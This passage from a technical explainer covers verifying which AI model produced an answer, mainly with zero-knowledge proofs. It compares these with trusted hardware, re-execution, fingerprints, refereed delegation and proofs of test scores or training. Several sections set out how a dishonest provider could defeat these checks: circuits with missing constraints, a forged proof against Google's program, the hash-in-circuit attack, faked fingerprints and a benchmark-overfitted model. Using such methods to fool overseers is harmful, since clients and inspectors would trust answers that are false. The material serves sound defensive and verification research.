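A proof of the run and a proof of optimality both take the objective, the limits and the data as given. Angel and colleagues acknowledge this, and assume that commitments to the inputs are available "by some means". In their school-admissions example, the school commits to its secret criteria before anyone applies, and to the students' materials afterwards. It can then prove that it admitted the best applicants by those criteria. Committing to the criteria first stops the school from adjusting them to favour a particular applicant, but a school that committed to unfair criteria could still produce a valid proof.

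An operator can manipulate the freight company's numbers just as easily. One who wants the northern depot idle can enter 0.5 instead of 3 as the value of a northern trip. The best plan is then (0, 2), with a value of 4, and the multipliers (0, 2/3, 0) certify it with a gap of zero. The operator can also leave out a limit. If a customer's contract requires two southern trips a day, (0, 2) is the only feasible plan, but without that requirement in the model, (3, 1) can be certified as optimal even though it breaks the contract.

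## Checking a proof and the ways it can fail

A verifier program prints "accept" or "reject". An "accept" is useful only if the client knows which statement the program checked and how likely it is to accept a false one. Before the freight company relies on a proof, it should confirm four things, in this order:

1. The commitment is the right one. The company gets it, and the digest of the model's tables and constants, from a registry or an evaluator it trusts, not from the provider.
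2. The public input and output match the exchange. The company compares the prompt's tokens, the reply, the decoding policy and the nonce with its own records.
3. The verifier program and its parameters are the right ones. With a virtual machine, for example, a verification key identifies the program that the proof is about.
4. The soundness level is high enough, under assumptions that the company accepts.

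Sable's verifier also compares the commitment, the digests and the policy with the expected ones before it runs the expensive checks, so it rejects a proof for different weights early. But a forged proof that fails only at the last spot check takes as long to reject as a valid one takes to accept.

A proof's parameters are easy to overlook. FlashProve-Next includes its two thresholds for tolerated errors in the public statement. A proof with thresholds of 0.5 and one with thresholds of 0.1 both end in "accept", although the first tolerates five times as much wrong computation.

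Soundness levels are also hard to compare. Solberg's 103.4 bits for Sable (an error of 2⁻¹⁰³·⁴) are for a single attempt, while Song's 40 bits for FlashProve-Next already allow for 2⁶⁴ attempts. With the same allowance, Sable has 103.4 − 64 = 39.4 bits, so the two levels are almost equal. (The claims they protect are not, since Song's bound applies only to errors above the thresholds.)

### Missing constraints

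A proof shows only that the prover's numbers satisfy the constraints in the circuit. If the developer leaves one out, wrong numbers may satisfy the rest. To divide 10 by 4, for instance, a circuit checks that

10 = 4q + r, with 0 ≤ r < 4,

which allows only q = 2 and r = 2. Without the limits on r, q = 5 and r = −10 also pass, as does any other q with a matching r. A provider could then choose the result of every division in the model, and probably the recommendation too.

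Honest runs never reveal a missing constraint, because the prover's numbers satisfy it anyway. Developers also have a reason to omit such checks, which add proving time without computing anything. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied which checks a developer can safely remove from circuits generated by EZKL and ZKML in *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*. Both systems build a circuit from templates, and each template includes every check it might need on its own. Once the templates are connected, some checks follow from others.

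Removing redundant checks is risky because two checks can each follow from the other. Suppose a circuit requires x + y = 10, with x and y both between 0 and 10. The limits on either variable follow from the equation and the limits on the other, so a developer can safely drop one set. But if the developer drops both, x = 50 and y = −40 pass. Xue and colleagues' tool removes a check only if it can derive the check from those that remain, without circular reasoning. It removed 25.5% of the constraints on average and reduced proving time by 33.4%. Earlier optimizers, which don't reason about the values that variables can take, removed at most 0.4%.

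Xue and colleagues also point out that missing constraints in deployed zero-knowledge systems have let attackers forge transactions. Sable had such a gap during development. The wrap-around described earlier for normalization can also occur in other steps that multiply a number by a power of two. The circuit limited the result of these steps but not the number being multiplied, so a dishonest prover could replace an out-of-range result with a wrapped-around one. A randomized search found inputs for which this worked, and Solberg added the missing limit. In a sample of Wikipedia text, 1.7% of the rows in two of the model's matrix products needed such a multiplication, so the limit matters in ordinary use.

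To find gaps like this, developers have to test dishonest proofs as well as honest ones. Solberg's tests corrupt every message in a small model's proof, one at a time, and confirm that the verifier rejects each result. Other tests forge particular wrap-arounds. One forgery changes every token the small model generates and would pass if one limit in the circuit were looser.

Tests cover only the forgeries that somebody thought of, so Solberg also proves by hand that each building block of the circuit has exactly one output that satisfies its constraints, as long as the weights and inputs are in range. If that proof is correct, no constraint is missing.

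### A valid proof of a faulty program

In spring 2026, Google's Quantum AI group announced a quantum circuit so efficient that early quantum computers could break elliptic-curve keys in as little as nine minutes. Google kept the circuit secret and published a zero-knowledge proof instead. The proof covered a program, run on the SP1 virtual machine, that tested the secret circuit on 9,024 random inputs and counted the resources it used.

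Two weeks later, in April, the security company Trail of Bits published a proof with better figures, which it explained in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*. The table compares it with Google's proofs for two versions of the circuit. Toffoli gates are operations that are especially hard to carry out on quantum hardware.

| | Google, fewer gates | Google, fewer qubits | Trail of Bits |
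|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 17 million | 17 million | 8.3 million |
| Qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates | 2.1 million | 2.7 million | 0 |

Trail of Bits forged its figures by exploiting two flaws in Google's program, not by making a discovery in quantum computing. The program did not check that the secret circuit was in a valid format, probably to save proving time, so some operations ran without being counted. It also accepted operations that erase information, which a quantum circuit can't do. The circuit behind the forged figures actually used almost 6 million Toffoli gates.

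The proof system worked correctly. The forged proof claimed that the program, run on some secret input, had reported these figures, and it had. Google's original verifier accepted the forged proof under the same verification key as the genuine ones, and no cryptographic test could distinguish them. An expert would have found zero Toffoli gates suspicious, but Trail of Bits could have made the program report a more believable number.

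A program that checks the freight company's plans could fail in the same way. If it adds up the costs of the trip types it recognizes and skips all others, a plan made up entirely of mislabelled trips would have a total cost of zero, and the provider could produce a valid proof of that total.

Such flaws are more serious when the input is secret, because only the program can check the input and it has to reject every malformed one. If Google had published its quantum circuit, anyone could have counted the gates. Trail of Bits found the flaws only because Google had published the program and good instructions for using it. A client should therefore be wary of a proof about a program that outsiders can't read.

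Google has since fixed the program, and Trail of Bits says the flaws don't affect Google's scientific claims. But anyone who still accepts proofs under the old verification key would also accept the forged figures, so the fix only protects recipients who stop using that key.

### Circuits that contain the hash function

Sable's soundness theorem treats the hash function as a source of random numbers, but a real hash function is a short program that a circuit can compute. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov used this in *How to Prove False Statements* (2025) to attack a standard argument that combines the GKR protocol with the Fiat–Shamir transformation. For any hash function, they can construct a circuit that lets a prover generate an accepted proof of a false output. Before that, researchers knew of such failures only in protocols designed to fail.

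In the earlier GKR example, a false message passed only if the challenge was 3 or 10. The prover couldn't arrange this because the circuit didn't depend on the challenge. But if a circuit computes the hash function, its values can depend on the challenge that will later be used to check them. The attack works for every hash function, so choosing a stronger one doesn't help.

Khovratovich and colleagues also showed that testing a circuit's outputs can't reveal this problem. For any circuit and any desired output, they can construct a second circuit that always computes the same results as the first but lets a prover "prove" the desired output. Even if the freight company's evaluator runs a circuit on a million depot problems and gets the right recommendation every time, the provider might still be able to prove the opposite recommendation. The evaluator has to examine the circuit itself, and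 the company has to check that the proof is for that exact circuit.

The danger is greatest when the party that generates the proofs also designs the circuit. A circuit for a published model architecture has no obvious need to compute the hash function used for the challenges, so a reviewer could reasonably question one that does.

The attack needs a circuit that can compute the hash function, so one repair is to use a hash function too complex for the circuit, such as one that needs more layers than the circuit has. Another is to restrict which circuits the system accepts. The first repair is hard to combine with recursion, where the outer circuit has to compute the inner proof's hashes. The circuit for Solberg's planned outer proof, for example, would compute the same function that produces Sable's challenges. The planned system's security would therefore depend on a circuit that the provider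 cannot change and that others have reviewed, though this doesn't mean that anyone can attack the system.

### Proven and conjectured bounds

Hash-based commitments need a further guarantee. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens involves about 32,600 columns of encoded data, and the verifier tests random combinations of these columns instead of each one separately. This should reveal any column that is far from every codeword (the list of values of a low-degree polynomial), because a random combination would almost certainly be far from every codeword too. The theorem that guarantees this is called a proximity gap.

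Errors can cancel in a combination. In the field with 97 elements, suppose two columns are wrong at the same position, one by 5 and the other by 7. If the verifier adds z times the second column to the first, the result is wrong by 5 + 7z, which is 0 for z = 27. One such cancellation does little harm, but a single z that cancels errors at many positions would bring the combination dangerously close to a codeword.

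How far the guarantee extends determines how much security each spot check adds. The table shows how many checks a code like Sable's, which doubles the length of the data, needs to match the roughly 73 bits of security that Sable's spot checks provide.

| Limit of the guarantee | Share of wrong positions | Chance that one check misses | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique decoding (proven) | 25% | 0.75 | 177 |
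| Johnson radius (proven) | 29% | 0.71 | 147 |
| Capacity (conjectured) | 50% | 0.50 | 74 |

Sable uses the Johnson radius with a small safety margin, so it needs 153 checks. Relying on the conjecture instead would roughly halve that number. The column values that the checks reveal take up 76 of the proof's 134.8 MiB, so relying on proven bounds adds about 39 MiB to it.

Recent results suggest that this tradeoff is worthwhile. *A Syndrome--Space Approach to Proximity Gaps and Correlated Agreement* (2026) cites impossibility results from 2025 showing that the unrestricted proximity gaps conjecture fails in some cases. Kambiré's *Proximity Gaps Conjecture Fails Near Capacity over Prime Fields* (2026) gives a full proof that it fails for a family of Reed–Solomon codes at distances just below capacity. The gap between those distances and capacity shrinks in proportion to 1/log n, where n is the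 length of the code.

These results remove part of the argument that forging a proof is hard, but they don't show how to forge one. If a designer uses 100 checks with Sable's code and assumes the conjecture up to capacity, the checks appear to give 100 bits of security, but the proven figure is at most 50. Much of the range between the Johnson radius and capacity remains open. According to *Locality of Curve-Decoding and Improved Proximity Gaps* (2026), the Ethereum Foundation is offering $1 million in prizes for settling the conjectures.

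Another option is to change the code or the way the columns are combined. *Optimal Proximity Gap for Folded Reed--Solomon Codes via Subspace Designs* (2026) proves the guarantee up to capacity for a variant of Reed–Solomon codes that groups several values into one larger symbol. With the usual ways of combining columns, the error probability grows with the length of the code, which reduces security by 24 bits for a code with 2²⁴ values. *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps* (2026) introduces a way of combining them that avoids this loss. Sable would gain little from it, since Sable draws these challenges from a field with about 2²⁴⁸ elements and has about 164 bits of security for this part of the analysis.

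Even though Sable uses proven bounds, it combines columns of different lengths and folds the data twice between commitments. Solberg knows of no published theorem that covers exactly this combination, and argues for it by applying known theorems one round at a time. The large margin can absorb small losses in that argument, but not a mistake in its logic.

### What machine-checked proofs cover

Machine-checked proofs can rule out mistakes in logic. Anthropic's team and its collaborators proved in Lean that FlashProve's protocol has completeness, soundness and zero knowledge. They also wrote two verifiers. According to Help Net Security, the slower one is written in Lean and has a Lean proof that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The faster one is written in C++ for everyday use. Infobae notes that it has no formal guarantee but agreed with the Lean verifier on every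 test proof.

That agreement is reassuring, but it is weak evidence of how the verifiers would handle forgeries that nobody included in the tests. For a decision as important as closing a depot, the company could run both verifiers, since the slower speed hardly matters for a single proof.

The prover has no formal guarantee either. This is mainly a problem for the provider, because a faulty prover could reveal the weights, for example by reusing its random masks. It is less of a problem for the client, because a faulty prover can't make a sound verifier accept a false claim.

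Anthropic warns that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code may not describe the same system. Somebody has to compare them by hand, and the repository includes an interactive tool to help. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions mean what their authors intended.

Dalal gives examples of errors from checking VEIL, the method for adding zero knowledge described earlier. Claude, which wrote most of the Lean code, sometimes reversed the order of "for every" and "there exists". This turns "for every lock there is a key that opens it" into a different claim, "there is a key that opens every lock". Claude also defined cheating provers that had less information than a real one would. A theorem about such provers can be correct without covering a real attack. Most of the human work went into reviewing the definitions and theorem statements,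 and Dalal recommends writing them by hand and leaving only the proofs to the model.

Song labels every technical claim about FlashProve-Next as proved in Lean, proved on paper, assumed, measured, estimated or open. This makes it easier to see that the 696 machine-checked declarations cover only part of the system. For example, the proof of zero knowledge for the newest version of the prover is still open.

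Other researchers are trying to close the gap between protocol and code. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) describes translating production code into Lean, using AI systems to search for proofs about it, and checking those proofs in Lean. The work targets basic components of RISC Zero, another virtual machine, and Plonky3, a library that SP1 uses.

Even a fully verified SP1 would have accepted Trail of Bits' figures, because the flaws were in the program that Google ran on it. To rule out those flaws formally, Google would have needed to define precisely what counts as a valid quantum circuit and how to count its gates, then prove that the program followed that definition for every input.

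## Choosing between a proof and cheaper evidence

Several other kinds of evidence can establish which model produced an answer with less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. Each requires the client to trust another party, hold the model's weights, or accept that some kinds of cheating will go unnoticed.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors can isolate a program from the rest of the machine and sign a statement of which program is running, a step called attestation. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes how this could work for a language model. As the server starts, a security chip hashes each piece of software, and the final hash identifies the server's code. A separate key server compares this hash with the hash of the reviewed code. It releases the keys for decrypting the weights and the prompts only if the two match.

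Anthropic aims to keep weights and prompts confidential, but a client could use the same kind of signed hash to check which program and weights answered its question. The provider computes no proof, but the client has to trust the chip's manufacturer and its key management. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current systems also give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, which matters here because a dishonest provider may have the server in its own building. Anthropic's design relies on data centre operators for physical security because methods for sharing encrypted memory with AI chips are not yet well established.

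### Running the model again

A verifier that has the weights can repeat the computation in one pass over the prompt and the finished reply, and it has to trust only its own computer. It must either reproduce the conditions of the original run or allow for rounding differences, unless it runs an integer version of the model.

The verifier can save work by checking only some replies. If a provider secretly uses a cheaper model for 5% of its replies, 100 random checks have a 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%, chance of finding at least one of them. But if the provider falsifies only the freight company's reply, out of a million that day, the same 100 checks have a one in 10,000 chance of finding it. Random checks therefore work well against routine cost-cutting, but a client with an important question needs its own reply checked.

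### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) makes re-execution tolerant of rounding. For every 32 new tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer. Large values vary little between GPUs, but small ones can round to zero on one machine and not on another. The provider stores the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through the 128 pairs of position and value, which avoids storing the positions separately. This takes 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for all the layer's values in an 8-billion-parameter model. A 512-token reply needs 16 of these records, or about 4 kilobytes.

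The verifier runs the model over the finished text and compares its own values with the recorded ones. Ong and colleagues say this can be up to 100 times faster than generating the text. In tests with four models and 2,000 prompts, the method accepted every honest reply and rejected every reply from the wrong model. It also detected every hidden system prompt, including a short instruction to praise tacos. It is less reliable at telling 8-bit from 16-bit arithmetic, where the difference is small.

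However, a matching fingerprint shows only that the right model processed the reply. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a provider can let a small model write the text and then run the large one over it once to get valid fingerprints. The provider could also have an employee write "Close the southern depot" and do the same. The verifier can reduce this problem, because its own pass also gives the model's score for each token. If "southern" has a very low score, the model probably didn't generate it.

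### Competing providers and a referee

If several providers can run the same model, the client can ask two of them and investigate only when they disagree. Suppose both run the small circuit from the GKR example, and one reports 41 while the other reports 42. They agree that the two products are 6 and 35, so they must disagree about the addition. A referee can settle the dispute by doing that one addition.

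*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) applies this idea to neural networks. The providers hash the inputs and outputs of every operation, and the referee finds the first operation where the hashes differ. It then repeats only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The client can act as the referee. The client gets the right answer if at least one provider is honest, but if all of them give the same wrong answer, no dispute arises and the client accepts it.

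Two honest providers must also get identical results on different GPUs. Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a library that fixes the order of floating-point operations. On A100 GPUs, it made a 1-billion-parameter Llama model 58% slower and an 8-billion-parameter one 98% slower. With two providers, the total work is therefore about three to four times that of a single ordinary run. RepOps supports only 32-bit arithmetic, so the factor would be higher compared with the 8-bit formats that many providers use.

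Arun and colleagues estimate that a cryptographic proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as the original computation. The 2026 systems reduced this to roughly 40 to 100 times, so refereed delegation now takes perhaps 10 to 25 times less computing than a proof, instead of thousands of times less.

### Opening one random path

In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider commits to every intermediate value of its run with a Merkle tree. The verifier picks a random output neuron, asks for the values and weights that produced it, and recomputes it. The verifier then repeats the check on a randomly chosen input of that neuron, and so on back to the prompt. The provider only hashes values it has already computed and reveals a few of them, so proving takes milliseconds instead of minutes.

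This works well against a provider that runs a different model, because most of the values along the path will be wrong. In one experiment, one version of ResNet-18, a small image classifier, had learned to tell dogs from cats, and another had learned to tell dogs from squirrels. Both recognized dogs well, but their intermediate values differed enough for the test to distinguish them. It also distinguished variants of Llama-2-7B. Three methods of forging the intermediate values failed on all of the millions of paths tested.

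A provider that changes a single value is much harder to catch. Suppose an output is 2a + b, with a = 3 and b = 4, so the correct result is 10. The provider claims that b = 9 and reports 15. The output passes the check, since 2 · 3 + 9 = 15. The verifier notices the change only if its path continues to b and it recomputes that value as 4. With two neurons, this happens half the time. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, the chance that one path reaches the altered value is at most 1/4,096, and the verifier would need about 2,800 paths to catch the change half the time. Using this method to protect language models against arbitrary cheating is still an open problem.

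Penalties can compensate for a low detection rate, but only if the provider has little to gain from cheating. If closing the southern depot is worth $50,000 to the provider and the chance of detection is 1/4,096, the penalty must exceed about $205 million for cheating to be unprofitable.

The opened paths also reveal some of the weights. Song's FlashProve-Next also samples parts of the computation, but checks them with zero-knowledge proofs. *TensorCommitments* (2026) replaces the ordinary hash tree with polynomial commitments to the internal values.

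The table compares these five methods with a zero-knowledge proof.

| Evidence | What the verifier must trust | What the verifier must hold | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware | The chip maker, its keys and the server's physical security | The hash of the approved software and model | Special hardware, but no proof |
| Re-execution | Its own computer | The weights and a machine that can run them | One pass over the text |
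| Fingerprints | That the right model also wrote the text | The weights and a machine that can run them | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, and one pass over the text |
| Refereed delegation | That at least one provider is honest | A commitment to the weights, and enough computing power for one operation | About 3 to 4 times the computation |
| Random path | That the provider did not alter just a few values | A commitment to the weights | Milliseconds of proving |
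| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptographic assumptions and the circuit | A commitment to the weights | About 40 to 100 times the computation |

### Checks hidden in an encrypted prompt

Some methods let a provider run a model on a prompt that it cannot read. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) uses them to hide a test in the prompt. The client inserts three extra tokens at random positions and arranges the attention step so that they don't affect the other tokens. It then compares the model's scores at these positions with a table that a trusted party prepared in advance. Rounding changed the scores by a total of at most about 11, while a single step of further training changed them by at least 471.

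The provider can still save work by skipping tokens. If three test tokens are added to a 100-token prompt and the provider skips one token at random, it avoids the test tokens with probability 100/103, or 97%. A second protocol therefore adds one of 100 secret disturbances to the ordinary tokens, and the client has to recover it from the output at each position. Recovery succeeds about 99% of the time. If errors at different positions are independent, an honest provider would pass at all 128 positions of a prompt with probability 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. The client would therefore have to tolerate a few errors, which would make it easier to skip tokens.

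Pal and colleagues report that the second protocol is about 15 times faster than zkLLM. With Llama-2-7B and a 128-token prompt, it took 22.1 seconds for one new token and 2,260 seconds for 100, while zkLLM took 369.7 and 35,860 seconds. The zkLLM figures are based on a separate proof for every token, but one proof can cover a whole finished reply. If that proof takes about as long as the one for a single token, the second protocol is faster only for replies of up to about 16 tokens and takes roughly six times as long for 100 tokens.

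Unlike zkLLM, it keeps the prompt secret from the provider. But it requires public weights, and its fast version needs two computing parties that don't collude.

### A client without the weights, and an auditor with them

Suppose the freight company uses a closed model that only one provider runs. The company can't repeat the computation or check a fingerprint without the weights, and there is no second provider to ask. Opening random paths would reveal weights the provider wants to keep secret. The private-inference protocols don't apply because they assume public weights. This leaves trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs.

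The proof is the better choice if the provider offers one, because attestation relies on trusted hardware, and the provider may control the building where that hardware stands. The price is hardly an obstacle for a single decision. But FlashProve's limits rule out long exchanges and randomly sampled replies, for which attestation would be more practical.

At present, the company is unlikely to get either. Ansari (*Beyond Training*, 2026) reviewed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as of May 2026 and found that none offered attestation or zero-knowledge proofs for individual answers through their APIs. The company would have to ask for such evidence in its contract or rely on an auditor.

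An auditor that holds the weights should normally run the model again. At the prices given earlier, this costs less than a sixtieth as much as a Sable proof. The auditor can also use the weights to test the model on other depot problems, which a proof of one answer doesn't allow. If the provider and the auditor use different GPUs, fingerprints can help the auditor distinguish rounding differences from cheating.

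The auditor's result convinces only people who trust the auditor, whereas anyone can check a proof. The two methods can therefore work together. The auditor vouches for the commitment, and clients check their proofs against it.

### What policy researchers expect

Researchers at the AViD workshop in May 2026 discussed how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems. According to the workshop report, proving which version of a model is running appears feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Developers have their own reason to want such a proof, since it could reveal whether an insider has tampered with a deployed model. The report also describes real-time proofs for the largest models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

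Ansari is more cautious about proofs. In a taxonomy of twenty ways to oversee AI models in use, dated 10 September 2026, Ansari rates zkML "Requires R&D", meaning key components are missing and deployment is roughly 5 to 10 years away. Ansari gives it this rating because zkML had been demonstrated only on small models and its overhead was orders of magnitude too high for commercial use. Ansari rates trusted hardware "Near-term" (2 to 3 years) because he considers the technology ready and attributes the delay to providers' product decisions.

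The point about small models no longer holds, because FlashProve, released on 2 November, works with a model of about 400 billion parameters. The overhead is still close to a factor of 100, which would be too much for a free chatbot that proved every answer but is acceptable for a decision about a depot.

"Near-term" now seems the more accurate rating for proofs of a single token after a short prompt. "Requires R&D" still fits proofs of long, randomly sampled answers from models with secret weights. Sable covers such answers but doesn't keep the weights secret, while FlashProve keeps them secret but doesn't cover long sampled answers. Even so, 5 to 10 years looks too long, because the field went from proving models with 13 billion parameters to proving models with 400 billion in two years.

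The rating for trusted hardware may be too optimistic. The AViD report notes that current systems are typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Ansari finds none of the twenty mechanisms adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that governments may refuse to limit their own AI development if they can't confirm that rivals are doing the same. If an agreement allows a country to deploy a model widely only after it passes certain safety tests, inspectors need to know that the model in use is the one that passed, preferably without seeing its weights. A proof of inference could let them confirm this.

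But Baker and colleagues list it as only part of the task. Inspectors also have to confirm the test results, account for all the computing in known data centres, and look for hidden ones. A country could prove every answer from its declared model and still run a forbidden one elsewhere. Baker and colleagues therefore combine technical checks on chips with power measurements, whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work. They expect the chip-based and sensor-based methods to remain open to circumvention until substantial further research is done.

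## Proving a model's test score or its training

The freight company can use a proof of one answer to check which weights produced it, but not how well those weights handle other depot questions or how the provider obtained them. The provider can prove more about the weights using the same commitment it uses for its answers.

### A score tied to the commitment

The provider commits to its model's weights, runs that model on every question of a fixed test, and proves that the answers came from it. The claim becomes "the model behind commitment C answered 900 of these 1,000 questions correctly". The public statement has to include a digest of the whole test so that the provider can't leave out questions the model got wrong.

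*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presented a general system for such claims. The system uses EZKL to turn a model into a circuit and makes a separate proof for each output. The last column of the table shows the paper's time for one output multiplied by 1,000.

| Model | Parameters | Proving time per output | Proving key | 1,000 outputs |
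|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 14 MB | 5 minutes |
| Small image network | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 390 MB | 52 minutes |
| LSTM, an older sequence model | 29,000 | 35 s | 4.1 GB | 10 hours |
| nanoGPT, a small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 219 GB | 32 days |

An output of nanoGPT is a single token, so a test with longer answers would have taken even longer.

By late 2026, cost is no longer the main obstacle to proving a test score. For a model with 400 billion secret parameters, proving the answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions of 1,024 tokens each would take about 2.6 hours on one H100 at FlashProve's speed. That would cost about $6.50 at $2.50 per hour. The proofs would take up 18.8 GB, and checking them one after another would take about five hours.

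The simplest way to publish the result is to bundle all the proofs, which also lets outsiders break down the score. Suppose 810 of the questions concern city depots and 190 concern rural ones. A model with 900 correct answers might have 786 right on city depots (97%) and 114 on rural ones (60%), which a rural freight company would want to know. But the bundle reveals every answer, and a competitor could use the answers to train a copy of the model. South and colleagues therefore describe another circuit that checks the individual proofs and reveals only the total.

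The test data can be secret too. In *ZKP-FedEval* (Commey, Appiah and colleagues, 2025), several parties train a shared model without pooling their data, and each proves that the model's error on its own data is below a threshold. The experiments cover two small networks. A recipient of such a proof can't see whether the data were a sensible test.

### What 900 correct answers establish

The proof rules out a false count, but the count still depends on which questions happened to be in the test. If the questions are random draws from the kind the company will ask, the standard error of the score is

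√(0.9 · 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the 90% score, from 88.1% to 91.9%. With 90 correct answers out of 100, it would run from about 84% to 96%. Narrowing the margin from 1.9 points to 1 point takes about 3,460 questions.

This calculation fails if the provider saw the questions before it committed to the weights. A provider could train the model on the 1,000 answers and prove a perfect score, even if the model does no better than chance on new questions about two depots. South and colleagues warn that a provider could overfit a model to the benchmark and then serve that same model, and every check would pass. Any published benchmark carries this risk for models trained after its publication.

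A valid proof of a test score can also mislead if the provider chose the questions. A model that is right 60% of the time answers about 6,000 of 10,000 questions correctly. The provider can make a 1,000-question test from 900 of those and 100 that the model got wrong, then produce a valid proof that it scored 90%.

Even with fresh questions, a provider can test many models and publish only the best result. If it committed to 100 versions in advance, each right 88% of the time with independent errors, the best score would average between 90% and 91%. The evaluator should therefore name the commitment to be tested before releasing the questions.

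Finally, the test questions have to resemble the ones the model will be asked later. A score on depots near motorways is weak evidence of how the model will do on depots that depend on a ferry. A 90% score is also an average, so the model may be much less reliable on the particular question the company asks.

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies how to reduce the evaluator's work when marking an answer is expensive, for example because it takes a human expert. It assumes that the evaluator collects the data after training and that the model then stays fixed. In the simplest version, the provider marks all the answers and the evaluator re-marks a random few. If the provider claims 900 correct answers but only 850 are correct, at least 50 marks are false, and re-marking 60 answers has about a 95% chance of finding one.

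In general, to tell apart two scores that differ by g, the evaluator needs on the order of 1/g² questions but has to mark only about 1/g of them. For a difference of 5 points (g = 0.05), that is 400 questions, of which the evaluator marks 20, ignoring constant factors. Couteau and colleagues also prove that any interactive proof needs on the order of 1/g² fresh questions, except when scores are close to 0 or 100%.

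Honest markers sometimes disagree, which limits how small a difference the protocol can detect. If the provider's and the evaluator's experts would mark 2% of the answers differently, the protocol works only for differences of more than 4 points.

### What a proof of training covers

A training proof shows that a model's weights came from a stated training process. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the public statement contains a hash of the starting weights, a description of the training program and a commitment to the dataset. The proof shows that running this program on this data turns the starting weights into the final ones.

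Training repeats a small correction many times. Take a model with one weight, w = 3, that predicts a depot's cost as w · x. For an example with x = 2 and a true cost of 10, it predicts 6, which is 4 too low. The squared error is 16, and its gradient (the rate at which it changes with w) is 2 · (−4) · 2 = −16. With a learning rate of 0.01, the new weight is 3 + 0.16 = 3.16. For each such step, the prover has to show that:

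- The example is in the committed dataset and is next in the training order.
- The forward pass, which makes the prediction, is correct.
- The backward pass, which computes the gradient for every trained weight, is correct.
- The new weights follow from the old ones, and the next step starts from them.

An inference proof covers only the forward pass, while a training proof must also cover the backward pass. The backward pass adds two matrix products for most of those in the forward pass, so the arithmetic roughly triples. The prover also has to account for all the gradients. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports that proving one training step for a 7-billion-parameter model allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The work fits on an 80 GB GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

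Training also needs more precise arithmetic. With a scale of 1/64, a correction of 0.005 rounds to zero, and the weight stops changing. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) reports proving times for MobileNet v2, an image classifier. Proving one training step on one image took 47.5 seconds with a scale of 1/4,096 and 328.3 seconds with 1/32,768. Each extra binary digit roughly doubles the time because it doubles the size of the lookup tables.

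The number of steps adds the most work to a training proof. A provider can choose to prove only the model answers that matter to someone, but a complete training proof must cover every step, because a single unproved step could change the weights arbitrarily.

### From logistic regression to language models

Garg and colleagues introduced zero-knowledge proofs of training in 2023, for logistic regression, a simple classifier. The same year, zkDL combined the training steps of image networks with tens of millions of parameters into one circuit. Kaizen, from 2024, improved how proofs of many steps combine into one, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). For an image network with 10.1 million parameters, Kaizen needed 882 seconds to prove each training step and 0.13 seconds to check the proof.

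Later systems handled language models by proving only fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices, so the commitment to the original weights stays valid for the whole run. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* gives proving times of 122 to 249 seconds per step, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, proving 1,000 steps takes almost three days on one GPU, and proving a million would take nearly eight years.

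In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose checking only a random sample of the steps in a large training run. The developer publishes hashes of intermediate values during training, and a device that the auditor controls records the traffic between machines. The auditor later picks steps at random, and the developer repeats them and proves that they match the records. The proof would cover the GPU's actual floating-point arithmetic instead of an integer version.

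They estimate this would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training, not counting the proofs themselves. They cite an earlier estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving training has an overhead factor of about 500,000. Nobody has built the system, and the proposal lists thirteen open problems. As with random checks of replies, a small sample would probably miss a single falsified step.

### Testing the result of training instead

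*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), published in October, proves only how well a finished model performs, although "PoT" stands for "proof of training". Leaving the training steps out of the proof avoids the computation they would require. The auditor picks a measure, the developer commits to the weights, and only then does the auditor choose the test texts. The developer then proves the model's result on those texts without revealing the weights.

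The default measure is the loss, which is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. Liang and colleagues cite an example in which further training on biomedical text reduced the loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99, which corresponds to a rise in the typical probability from about 27% to 37%. An auditor could also compare the loss on texts about two groups of people, or measure it on a single document, where an unusually low loss suggests that the model has memorized the text.

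Liang and colleagues report proving times for a 512-token text on an A100 GPU of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for 13 billion. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. The smaller models' proofs are 17 to 20 MiB. Committing to their weights takes 138 to 206 seconds but is done only once per model.

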